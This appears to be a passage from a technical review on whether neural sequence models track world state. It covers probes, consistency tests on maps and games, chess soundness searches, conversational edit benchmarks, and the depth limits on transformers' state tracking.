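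*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) sets a stricter floor for Othello probes by measuring how well each square can be predicted from summaries of the game that never compute a flip. The richest summary records whether a player has ever placed a disc on the square, which player it was, and how many moves ago. This gives the board as it would look if discs kept their first colour. A probe is evidence of a world model only to the extent that it beats this floor, since the flips are the part that requires tracking a changing state. On this test, too, the evidence is strongest for the encoding relative to the player to move.

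A probe can be perfectly accurate even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network whose activations are divided into two halves, with a world model in the first half and the rest of the network reading only the second. A probe would find the world model, even though it would have no effect on the network's output. A residual stream also contains thousands of numbers, so some weighted sum of them will match some simple property of the input by chance or as a by-product of other computation.

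Only an intervention can rule this out, and interventions can also mislead. The maze models responded more to added connections than to removed ones, so a researcher who tested only removals would have underestimated the map's role. In Othello-GPT, editing too few layers had little effect on the output because the untouched layers and positions still carried the original board.

Failed probes are at least as easy to misread. The black-and-white probes suggested that Othello-GPT had no linear representation of the board, and someone who probed only the Sudoku model's cells would underestimate it. Both models represented the state in other variables. A negative result therefore applies only to the variable, layer and token position that the researcher chose.

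Accuracy per square can also overstate how well a model tracks the whole board. If 99.6% of squares are right and the errors are independent, all 64 are right in only about 77% of positions. The errors probably cluster, which would make more boards entirely correct. But a probe that scores each square separately does not test whether the squares together form a possible position.

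## Whether the recovered state is consistent

Probe accuracy and legal-move rates are measured one position at a time. A model can score well on both and still treat the same board differently depending on the order of moves that produced it, or fail to distinguish two boards that have the same legal moves now but different ones later in the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests for these inconsistencies. The tests apply to any domain that is a deterministic finite automaton, which means that it has finitely many states and that the current state and next token determine the next state. Board games and street maps are examples.

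Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has fully recovered the automaton if it is right about every possible next token after every legal sequence, but a model that is almost always right may have recovered nothing. Their example is a simplified Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that has no information about the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 is right as long as no column has filled up. On a grid with 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

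### Two tests on a four-street map

The tests build on the Myhill-Nerode theorem from the 1950s. By this theorem, any two different states of a minimal automaton have at least one continuation that is legal from only one of them. That continuation can be long. For one pair of Connect Four boards, the shortest has four moves, and about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate the boards.

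Suppose a town has five crossings in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, with a street between each neighbouring pair. Every drive starts at crossing 1, and each token is E or W. The histories E and EEW both lead to crossing 2, and EE leads to crossing 3.

The compression test compares two histories that reach the same state, such as E and EEW, so the same continuations are legal after both. If a model allows WW after EEW but rejects it after E, it treats the same crossing as two different ones.

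The distinction test compares histories that reach different states, such as E, which ends at crossing 2, and EE, which ends at crossing 3. A driver can go east or west from either crossing, so the next token alone cannot distinguish them. The continuation WW can, because it is legal from crossing 3 but leaves the map from crossing 2. If the model allows WW after both histories, it fails to distinguish the two crossings on this continuation.

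To turn this into scores, let $L(q)$ be the continuations that are legal from state $q$, and $L_m(s)$ those that the model allows after history $s$. The boundary $B(q_1, q_2)$ contains the continuations that are legal from $q_1$ and become illegal from $q_2$ only at their last token. For crossings 3 and 2, and up to four moves, it is {WW, EWWW, WEWW}. $B_m(s_1, s_2)$ is the same set computed from what the model allows. Then

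$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m|}.$$

If a model separates the two crossings on WW but not on the two longer continuations, its recall is 1/3. If its own boundary consists of WW and EE, its precision is 1/2, because EE is legal from both crossings. In the compression test, both histories lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty. The pair scores 0 if the model allows even one continuation after one history but not the other.

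A language model gives every token some probability, so deciding which continuations it allows requires a threshold. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if each of its tokens has a probability above 1%. They cannot check every continuation, so they sample 30 from the model.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built their main example from records of taxi rides in Manhattan, on a street graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and then a list of compass directions. They made three training sets: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. They trained transformers from scratch on each set and report results for the best model for each, which had 89.3 million parameters for the shortest paths and 1.5 billion for the other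 two.

On new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of the generated routes were valid. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time. The table shows the three models' results on the older and new measures. For the detour columns, the experimenters replaced turns with random legal ones at the given rate, always leaving a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
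|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The percentages for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. With detours at half of all turns, the first two models produced no valid routes, while 97% of the random-walk model's routes were valid. The gap is probably because shortest paths never include a legal turn that leads away from the destination. Training on them therefore doesn't teach a model to distinguish impossible turns from merely bad ones, or to recover from a bad one. Size does not explain the gap, since the noisy-shortest-path model has as many parameters as the random-walk model.

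The random-walk model's compression score is harder to interpret. When the test covers only the next token, the model scores 100%, so its inconsistencies appear only over longer continuations. The score also depends on the threshold. Compression rises to 0.79 when the threshold is 0.01% instead of 1%, while distinction hardly changes. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be legal turns whose probability is just above 1% after one history and just below it after another. The two shortest-path models do badly on distinction at every threshold.

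Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk model. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections, uses real streets wherever a route allows it, and adds a false street only where the model makes an impossible turn. Some streets on this map run east although they are labeled northwest, and some would need flyovers to pass above other streets. As a control, they added random errors to valid routes at the model's error rate, and the map from those routes was much closer to Manhattan. The model's errors are therefore more than occasional random slips in otherwise correct routes. However, the map is not a picture of something inside the network, because the algorithm has to draw a street for each wrong turn, even if the model would turn differently at the same intersection on another trip.

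### Othello and seating puzzles

The same tests separate two Othello models that perform similarly on legal moves and probes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues released one model trained on random legal games (the Othello-GPT of the previous section) and one trained on championship games. The random-game model scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The championship model scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game model's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the championship model's. So the best-known evidence that a transformer represents the board internally comes from a model that also passes the consistency tests.

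Vafa and colleagues tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. For most states, when two lists of statements left the same arrangements open, GPT-4 gave different answers about whether a further statement was possible. The highest compression score in the results table is 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although the paper's text reports that all models scored below 0.40. No model's distinction recall exceeded 0.60.

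The compression score counts a state as a failure if there is even one disagreement in five sampled statements. A model with an independent 16% chance of misjudging each statement would also score about 0.21. GPT-4's result could therefore come from ordinary reasoning errors on partly specified puzzles rather than from two incompatible representations of the same state. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

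### Learning a new task from few examples

These tests examine a model on the task it has already learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an inductive-bias probe, which tests how a model generalises when it learns a new task. If a model organises its inputs by their true state, it should also extrapolate by state from a handful of examples.

On the four-street map, the experimenter would give each crossing a random label, for example 1 for crossing 2 and 0 for crossing 3. They would then fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further, on 100 labelled histories and have it label new ones. They would repeat this with 100 different labellings. The histories E and EEW should get the same label as each other every time, and E and EE should often get different ones. With $\hat m_D$ for the model after fine-tuning on dataset $D$ and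 $\phi(x)$ for the state that history $x$ reaches, the two scores are

$$R = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad D_{\text{score}} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

$R$ measures whether the model respects the state, and $D_{\text{score}}$ measures whether it distinguishes between states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

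One of their domains is this map with an added token for standing still. All their models predicted legal moves 100% of the time. The transformer scored 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures.

In Othello, the transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its two scores were 0.70 and 0.62. The same network without any training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training on games had not given the model a tendency to generalise by board. Vafa and colleagues suspected that it grouped boards by their legal next moves. The score for distinguishing boards supports this, because it was lower when two different boards had the same legal moves (0.46) than when they did not (0.63). They also fine-tuned a Mamba model, a recurrent type, to write out the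 whole board. Its boards often had some squares wrong but exactly the right legal moves.

The Othello scores understate what the models learned about the board. Each board gets its own random label, so two boards that differ in a single disc are as likely to have different labels as any other pair. A model that represents each square accurately and separately would still tend to give those two boards the same label, which lowers its score when their labels differ. Training on Othello helped a great deal on more natural functions of the board. For example, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% when the new task was to determine which colour had more discs.

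### Orbits without forces

For a test in physics, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' coordinates. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. In Newtonian mechanics, the next position follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the force between a planet and its sun is

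$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict this force and then ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of which was Newton's law. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple predictor given the true state and the same training labels led to the correct law all five times, so the labels contained enough information to recover it.

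One objection is that a model trained on paths alone could not know a planet's mass $m_1$, because light and heavy planets follow nearly the same orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which leaves only the distance to vary within a system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the regression gave $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which at least rises with one mass and falls with distance, but is still wrong.

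In a smaller test on five solar systems, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all from 2025) received 450 positions per system and 10 of the force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers can learn the missing force, depending on their context length. Linear probes find Newtonian quantities, such as the force, at a context length of 2 and Keplerian ones, such as the dimensions of the ellipse, at a length of 100, with a gradual transition in between. A plausible reason is that two positions give the location and velocity, so the model needs something like the force to work out the next step, whereas with a hundred positions in its cache it can fit the curve instead.

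### Searching for illegal moves in chess

The compression and distinction scores depend on a probability threshold. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by searching for counterexamples. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence, so one illegal move disproves soundness. In their tests, the model plays black against an adversary that always moves legally and wins if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. Their strongest adversary tries every legal white move and picks the one after which the model assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply.

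Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models of 86 million parameters on six datasets with four training objectives. They ran each adversary from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the training games. The table shows results for three of the models trained on ordinary next-token prediction. Lichess is a website where people play chess.

| Training games | Legal moves on new games | Failures against random moves | Failures against the strongest adversary |
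|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.9% | 11% | about 39% |

More training data made the models more robust throughout. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the strongest adversary forced an illegal move in 45% of games and a wrong game ending in 50%.

The Lichess model looks much sounder than the others, but this depends on familiar openings. When Balogh and Jelasity began games with 20 random legal moves, the strongest adversary succeeded 67% of the time, rising to 86% with 60 random moves. A model trained on human games also has fewer chances to make an error against a weak opponent. The Lichess model's games against an opponent that moved at random lasted only 50 moves on average after the opening, probably because it often won quickly.

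The researchers also trained models to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves instead of predicting the move that was played. This teaches the rules more directly, and games against random moves then lasted 132 moves on average for the Lichess data, but the failure rate rose from 11% to 91%. Many of these models break down abruptly once a game exceeds 150 moves, the longest length in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract board representation, which would not depend on the length of the game. But the breakdown may be partly due to the models' GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each token position, because the positions beyond the longest training game received no training. Models with the LLaMA design, which rotates keys and queries instead, could still make some legal moves past that point, but their overall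 failure rates were no better.

Balogh and Jelasity also question whether the board that a probe finds has any influence on the moves. One of their adversaries picks the white move that makes a linear probe's board as wrong as possible. This adversary was often weaker than random play. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it forced an illegal move in 54% of games, compared with 67% for random moves. Only 14% of the illegal moves it forced from that model were legal on the probe's board, so a mistaken board rarely accounts for the error. Training the model and the probe together produced almost perfect probes on the large datasets but hardly improved soundness. In the final layer's vector, the direction that would most improve the probe was almost perpendicular to the one that would most improve the next-token prediction.

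This is good evidence that a highly accurate board probe does not guarantee legal moves. It is weaker evidence that the models do not use a board at all. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where the model may have already turned the board into move probabilities and no longer need it. Two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular anyway. Balogh and Jelasity also did not edit the activations. Nanda and colleagues did this for Othello and Karvonen did it for chess, showing that changing the model's board changes its moves. Their results and Balogh and Jelasity's can both hold if a model uses its board for most moves but does not apply every rule correctly, such as the rule that a player in check must get out of it.

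### Small edits to a conversation

Games and maps have exact rules, so every error is easy to identify. In conversation, people mention where things are in passing and often leave part of their meaning implicit. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGWORLD*, test whether a model's answers follow small changes to such a conversation. They use seven kinds of edit:

- negating a statement
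- substituting one object for another
- swapping two objects
- changing a number
- changing a quantifier, such as "all" to "some"
- changing "and" to "or"
- adding a detail that conflicts with common sense

In one example, a speaker asked about oranges in the garage says he left the watermelons there. After the edit, he says he left the oranges there. The model then has to answer a yes-or-no question about the conversation.

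Average accuracy falls only slightly after the edits. On the hand-written part of the benchmark, GPT-3.5 went from 71.4% on the original conversations to 70.9% on the edited ones, and Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, went from 78.6% to 74.1%. Scores are much lower on what Vashistha and colleagues call robust accuracy, which requires a correct answer to the original and all its edited versions: 42.9% for GPT-3.5 and 49.0% for Phi-3.5-mini.

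Robust accuracy would fall even if the edits caused no special difficulty, because a model that answers 74% of questions correctly and makes its errors independently would answer all five related questions correctly only 22% of the time. The models did better than that, so their errors cluster in certain conversations. Some models are also strongly biased toward one answer. Llama-3.2-1B was right on 96% of the questions whose answer is "no" and on 11% of those whose answer is "yes", which suggests that it mostly answered "no" regardless of the conversation.

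To find the source of the errors in Phi-3.5-mini, Vashistha and colleagues set the output of one feed-forward layer at a time to zero. Accuracy fell when they did this to layer 2, 9 or 16. It rose for layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31, so they call these layers harmful. The harmful layers had the largest effect on examples that changed between "and" and "or", and the smallest on examples that swapped objects. The researchers attribute the harm to spurious signals and shortcuts, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because removing a layer can also raise accuracy by shifting the balance between "yes" and "no" answers. Further training on automatically generated examples raised the robust accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 49.0% to 59.2%, so training can correct at least part of the weakness.

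### Partial models

One can reply to these results that a model needs only the distinctions its task requires. Kepler's ellipses are a model of the solar system even though they describe the planets' orbits without any concept of force. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition allows such partial models, since it does not require a world model to include the full state.

This reply works well for states that a model merges. The orbit model never needed the force to predict positions. Othello boards with the same legal moves are a less clear case, because their legal moves can differ later in the game. A recurrent network that merged two such boards would permanently lose the difference, but a transformer can recover it because it recomputes the board from all the earlier moves.

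The reply also covers some states that a model splits. In human games, the moves that led to a position carry information about the players' skill, and Karvonen found that a chess model encodes this skill. A model can then be right to make different predictions for the next move after two histories that lead to the same board, but a 1% threshold may count this as a compression failure.

It does not cover impossible turns and illegal moves. A taxi model that outputs a nonexistent street after a detour fails at the task it was trained on, as does a chess model that outputs an illegal move from a legal position. At most, one can claim that such a model is local, meaning that it holds near the training data. For the shortest-path taxi model, that region is small, since replacing 1% of the turns with other legal ones made 31% of its routes invalid.

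## Repeated updates and the limit set by depth

To follow a story, a program or a game one step at a time, a system applies the same rule over and over. If $s_t$ is the world state after change number $t$, and $x_t$ is the text that describes this change, then

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t).$$

A recurrent network can apply this rule in a loop, but a transformer can't, because it has to compute each new state at least one layer above the last. Mozer and colleagues describe the state as moving up the stack with each change until no layers are left. A model that tracks the world this way can follow at most as many changes as it has layers.

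Othello-GPT avoids this by recomputing the board from all earlier moves at every turn. How far that approach can go with a fixed number of layers depends on how the changes build on one another.

### Eight swaps of three cups

Suppose a red, a green and a blue cup stand in positions 1, 2 and 3, and someone swaps two of them eight times.

| Swap | Positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | green, red, blue |
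| 2 | 2 and 3 | green, blue, red |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | red, blue, green |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | blue, red, green |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | blue, green, red |
| 6 | 1 and 2 | green, blue, red |
| 7 | 2 and 3 | green, red, blue |
| 8 | 1 and 3 | blue, red, green |

Each row depends on the row above it, so a model that fills in the table from top to bottom needs at least eight layers.

It can also combine the swaps before applying them to the cups. Swaps 1 and 2 together move every cup one place left, with the leftmost cup going to the right end. Swaps 3 and 4 do the same, swaps 5 and 6 move every cup one place right, and swaps 7 and 8 move every cup one place left. At the next level, the first four swaps add up to two places left, which is the same as one place right, and the last four cancel out. At the third level, all eight amount to one place right. This turns red, green, blue into blue, red, green, as in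 the last row.

Combining neighbours in pairs like this is called an associative scan. It takes three levels for eight swaps, seven for 100 and 20 for a million. The method works because the grouping of the swaps doesn't affect the result, although their order does.

In a transformer, all tokens can do this at the same time. After layer 1, the token for swap 8 holds the combined effect of swaps 7 and 8. In layer 2 it reads the token for swap 6, which holds swaps 5 and 6. In layer 3 it reads the token for swap 4, which by then holds swaps 1 to 4. So the cached vectors in the middle layers describe combined changes over recent stretches of text, and a probe for the order of the cups could fail there even though later layers will reach the right answer.

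The scan needs a compact way to write down a combined change. Any series of swaps of three cups amounts to one of six rearrangements. In general, describing a combined change to a system with $N$ possible states takes a table with $N$ entries, which list where each state ends up. Such a table would be far too large for Othello, where 64 squares with three possible contents each give a vast number of boards. A scan over Othello moves would work only if their combined effect had a much shorter description.

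### Which stories need a long chain

Many changes don't depend on earlier ones. If a text says that Ann puts the key in the blue box, the key is there regardless of where it was before, and the model only has to find the latest sentence about where the key was put. If two objects move independently, the model can track each one separately. Mozer and colleagues attribute much of the transformer's success to such cases, in which the model can look things up in the context instead of tracking them.

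Exchanges are harder to track. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of five people who each hold a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and then trade coins. Finding the odd coin afterward can require knowing every trade. Small differences in format can change the difficulty. According to Merrill and colleagues, the coin story belongs to this hardest class of problems, but the format that Kim and Schuster (2023) used to test entity tracking in language models does not.

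Tracking a chessboard also belongs to this class of problems if each move is written only as a start square and a target square. Merrill and colleagues place a black rook and four black queens side by side on the back rank and give a sequence of twelve moves that swaps the pieces on two of those five squares. Six of the moves are the white king stepping back and forth. Any series of swaps of five objects can be translated into chess moves this way, so tracking the chessboard is at least as hard as tracking the swaps. Standard chess notation also names the type of piece that moves, which may make the task easier.

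### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Complexity theorists classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. The class TC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. Besides the usual logic gates, these circuits have threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. In NC1, each gate has only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

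In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. The proof allows the precision to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Barrington had shown in the 1980s that the word problem for the group $S_5$, which is to find the final order of five objects after a sequence of rearrangements, is NC1-complete. This means that a simple translation turns every other problem in NC1 into this one.

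Together, these results mean that if a fixed-depth transformer solved the five-object task at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most experts believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0.

The result concerns exact answers at all lengths, so it doesn't establish whether a given model can handle 50 swaps. It also applies only when the model answers directly. A model can get around the limit by writing out enough intermediate states as tokens.

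Making the model wider hardly helps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with input length.

### How few layers are enough

Three cups don't even require a scan. A swap of positions $i$ and $j$ moves the cup at position $p$ to position $i + j - p$, give or take a multiple of 3. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2 sends a cup at 1 to 2, and leaves a cup at 3 in place because $3 - 3 = 0$ counts as position 3. With $c_t = i + j$ for swap number $t$, the position after eight swaps is

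$$p_8 = c_8 - c_7 + c_6 - c_5 + c_4 - c_3 + c_2 - c_1 + p_0$$

up to a multiple of 3. In the table, the $c$ terms add up to $-2$. The red cup started at position 1, so it ends at $-1$, which is position 2.

The terms in this sum don't depend on one another, so a model can collect them all in parallel. It then has to reduce the sum to its remainder after division by 3. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a seven-layer transformer that computes such remainders for integers no larger than the token's position.

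Mathematicians call a group *solvable* if it can be built up from simple counts in this way. The rearrangements of three or four objects form solvable groups, but those of five do not. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) constructed constant-depth transformers for all solvable finite automata. For finite automata in general, they used an associative scan, whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. They call both constructions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than there are steps.

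Merrill and Sabharwal object that Liu and colleagues' scan needs different weights for each input length and an unusual architecture without residual connections. Their own version keeps residual connections and uses one set of weights for all lengths. It repeats a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times for an input of $n$ tokens and adds nine final layers. If the weights can vary by layer and input length, $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough.

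By this formula, for any given finite automaton, some 32-layer transformer can run it on up to 64 tokens, and some 80-layer transformer on up to 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which are the limits if the logarithm isn't rounded up. These transformers have hand-chosen weights and only run the automaton, while a language model has to use the same layers for everything else it predicts.

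Mozer and colleagues describe logarithmic depth as both necessary and sufficient. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that it is sufficient and that constant depth is not, unless TC0 equals NC1. Their proofs don't rule out that a depth growing more slowly than the logarithm would also be sufficient. For one entity-tracking task, Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Fagnou and colleagues (2024) that $n$ changes require $\log n + 1$ layers.

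Transformers probably cannot solve some problems even at logarithmic depth. One is computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. A transformer of this depth could do that only if every polynomial-time problem could be parallelised in a similar way.

### What training finds

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that amount to an even number of swaps. This group, called $A_5$, is as hard as the full set of 120. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements, and the model had to give the combined result after each one. For each depth from 6 to 24 layers, they recorded the last position $n$ at which the best run was at least 95% accurate. The results followed

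$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

closely, where $d$ is the number of layers. On this line, 6 layers reach about 23 rearrangements, 12 layers about 55 and 24 layers about 313. Doubling the length therefore takes about five more layers.

The slope is close to the theory's 4 layers per doubling, which Merrill and Sabharwal take as evidence that the networks learned a similar construction. But the networks handled much longer inputs than the formula above guarantees, which is only 16 tokens for 24 layers. Part of the difference may be that the construction is always right, while the networks were allowed an error rate of up to 5%.

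Width mattered far less than depth, as predicted. At six layers, doubling the width of the residual stream let a model handle about seven more rearrangements. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of about 18,000 to handle 60.

Trained transformers can also fall short of what constant-depth circuits can do. Merrill and colleagues compared tasks based on three groups of 60 elements: addition modulo 60, $A_5$, and $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, a solvable group in which the order of multiplication still matters. Constant-depth circuits can solve the $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ task, yet the transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, much as they did for $A_5$. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether transformers can't express everything in TC0, or can express a constant-depth solution here but have trouble learning it.

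When training does find a shortcut, it may be fragile. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on many automata, and the learned shortcuts often failed on inputs unlike the training data. Guiding the models towards step-by-step solutions made them more robust.

### Which recurrent layers escape the limit

A recurrent network passes $s_{t-1}$ to the next token within the same layer, so a longer sequence takes more time but requires no more depth. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, a one-layer recurrent network learned all three tasks at arbitrary length.

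State-space models also carry a state from token to token, and many people expected them to share this ability. Their layers compute

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the state and $A_t$ and $B_t$ are matrices. Merrill and colleagues prove that two well-known designs stay within TC0, like transformers. In S4, the matrix $A$ is the same at every step, so its effect over $k$ steps is simply its $k$-th power. In Mamba, $A_t$ depends on the input but is diagonal, so it only rescales each entry of the state by a number. The order of such rescalings doesn't matter, whereas the order of swaps does.

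In practice, S4 and Mamba also needed more layers for longer sequences in the two tasks where order matters. They often needed fewer than the transformer, though, so their state helped somewhat. Architectures can also differ on problems within TC0. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) notes, for example, that transformers are better than state-space models at copying strings.

One solution is to multiply the state by a full matrix that depends on the current token. For a token that describes a swap, this matrix can swap two of the state's entries. Merrill and colleagues prove that one layer of this kind can run any finite automaton, and in their experiments it learned $A_5$. An associative scan can still parallelise training by multiplying the matrices in pairs. Applying a nonlinear function to the state at every step also works, but this makes the layer a true recurrent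 network, and it is less clear how to parallelise that.

Later designs get the same benefit from simpler matrices. DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, multiplies its state by $I - \beta k^{\top} k$, where $k$ is a key of length 1. If $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, this can only shrink the part of the state that lies along $k$. If $\beta$ can go up to 2, the matrix can also reverse that part. With $\beta = 2$ and $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, it becomes

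$$I - 2k^{\top}k = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps two entries. Mozer and colleagues credit Grazzi and colleagues (2025) with this extension to negative eigenvalues, which makes DeltaNet more expressive than a standard transformer while keeping its training parallel. A more complicated rearrangement takes several swaps, and a variant called DeltaProduct performs several steps per token.

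Mozer and colleagues also name RWKV-7 and PaTH attention as designs that go beyond ordinary transformers in state tracking and remain competitive as language models. They argue that a model still needs sequential processing during training to track states under arbitrary update rules. In their view, repeating a transformer's layers does not remove the limit, because each new state must still be at a greater depth than the last. This is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's results, in which a repeated block handles longer inputs only because the number of repetitions grows with input length.

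### Four ways to compose permutations

The fitted line for $A_5$ suggests that trained transformers use something like a scan, but it doesn't show what happens inside them. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the algorithm. They trained models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Each task had a million sequences, and they set aside a tenth of these for analysis. Most of their detailed results come from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text.

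They considered four algorithms. The sequential one applies one rearrangement per layer, and the associative one is the scan. The parallel one finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, as the formula for three cups does. The fourth first determines parity (whether the rearrangements so far amount to an even or an odd number of swaps) and then works out the rest with a scan. Finding the parity requires only a count of the odd rearrangements. Knowing it rules out half the possible orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five.

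To tell them apart, the researchers used a form of activation patching. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changes the final order. They then ran the changed sequence, restoring the original activations at one layer for all tokens up to a chosen point. If the answer reverted to the original, the model was still using information about the first rearrangement from somewhere in that stretch. In a scan, this information moves to token 2, then token 4, then token 8, so the restored stretch has to double with each layer. The researchers also trained linear probes at every layer to read the final order and its parity.

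| Algorithm | Tokens to restore at layer $l$ | What the probes find at layer $l$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | about $l$ | final order for sequences up to length $l$ |
| Parallel | the first token in early layers, the whole sequence later | final order for all lengths after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | about $2^l$ | final order for sequences up to about $2^l$ |
| Parity first | about $2^l$ if both inputs have the same parity, otherwise the whole sequence once parity is known | parity for all lengths after a few layers, final order up to about $2^l$ |

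Averaging the parity-first patching results over both kinds of input produces a middle region where restoring a stretch only partly restores the answer.

Trained models matched either the associative pattern or the parity-first pattern, for both three and five objects. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithms. Twelve layers are too few to apply 100 rearrangements one by one, so the absence of the sequential algorithm was expected. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative, because that algorithm would have worked for three objects.

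Other measurements support the distinction between parity-first and associative models. In parity-first models, some early attention heads attend mainly to odd rearrangements, as a parity count would require. One such head in a three-object model did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most about 3% for any head in an associative model trained on the same task. In associative models, the strongest attention links form an irregular tree that covers longer stretches of the sequence in higher layers. Parity-first models for three objects also represent the six possible orders as the corners of a triangular prism, with even orders on one triangular face and odd orders on the other. In those for five objects, the non-parity part of the representation is less orderly.

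Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a model that uses one of these algorithms must show its pattern, but showing the pattern does not prove that the model uses exactly that algorithm. The actual computation may be messier.

### How training selects the algorithm

Two runs that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm after pretraining on text and the parity-first one when trained from scratch.

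An intermediate training task could influence which algorithm a model learned. Models that Li, Guo and Andreas first trained to predict parity went on to learn the parity-first algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the scan. When they first trained models from scratch on artificial documents in which some rearrangements tended to occur together, as words on one topic do, the models always learned the scan. Training first on random documents had no such effect. Gradually increasing the sequence length did not favour either algorithm. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the scan and three learned the parity-first algorithm.

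The algorithms also produce different learning curves. Parity-first models learn the parity of the whole 100-step sequence before they start to get the exact order right. Associative models improve on parity and order together, and they tend to learn faster and reach a lower error.

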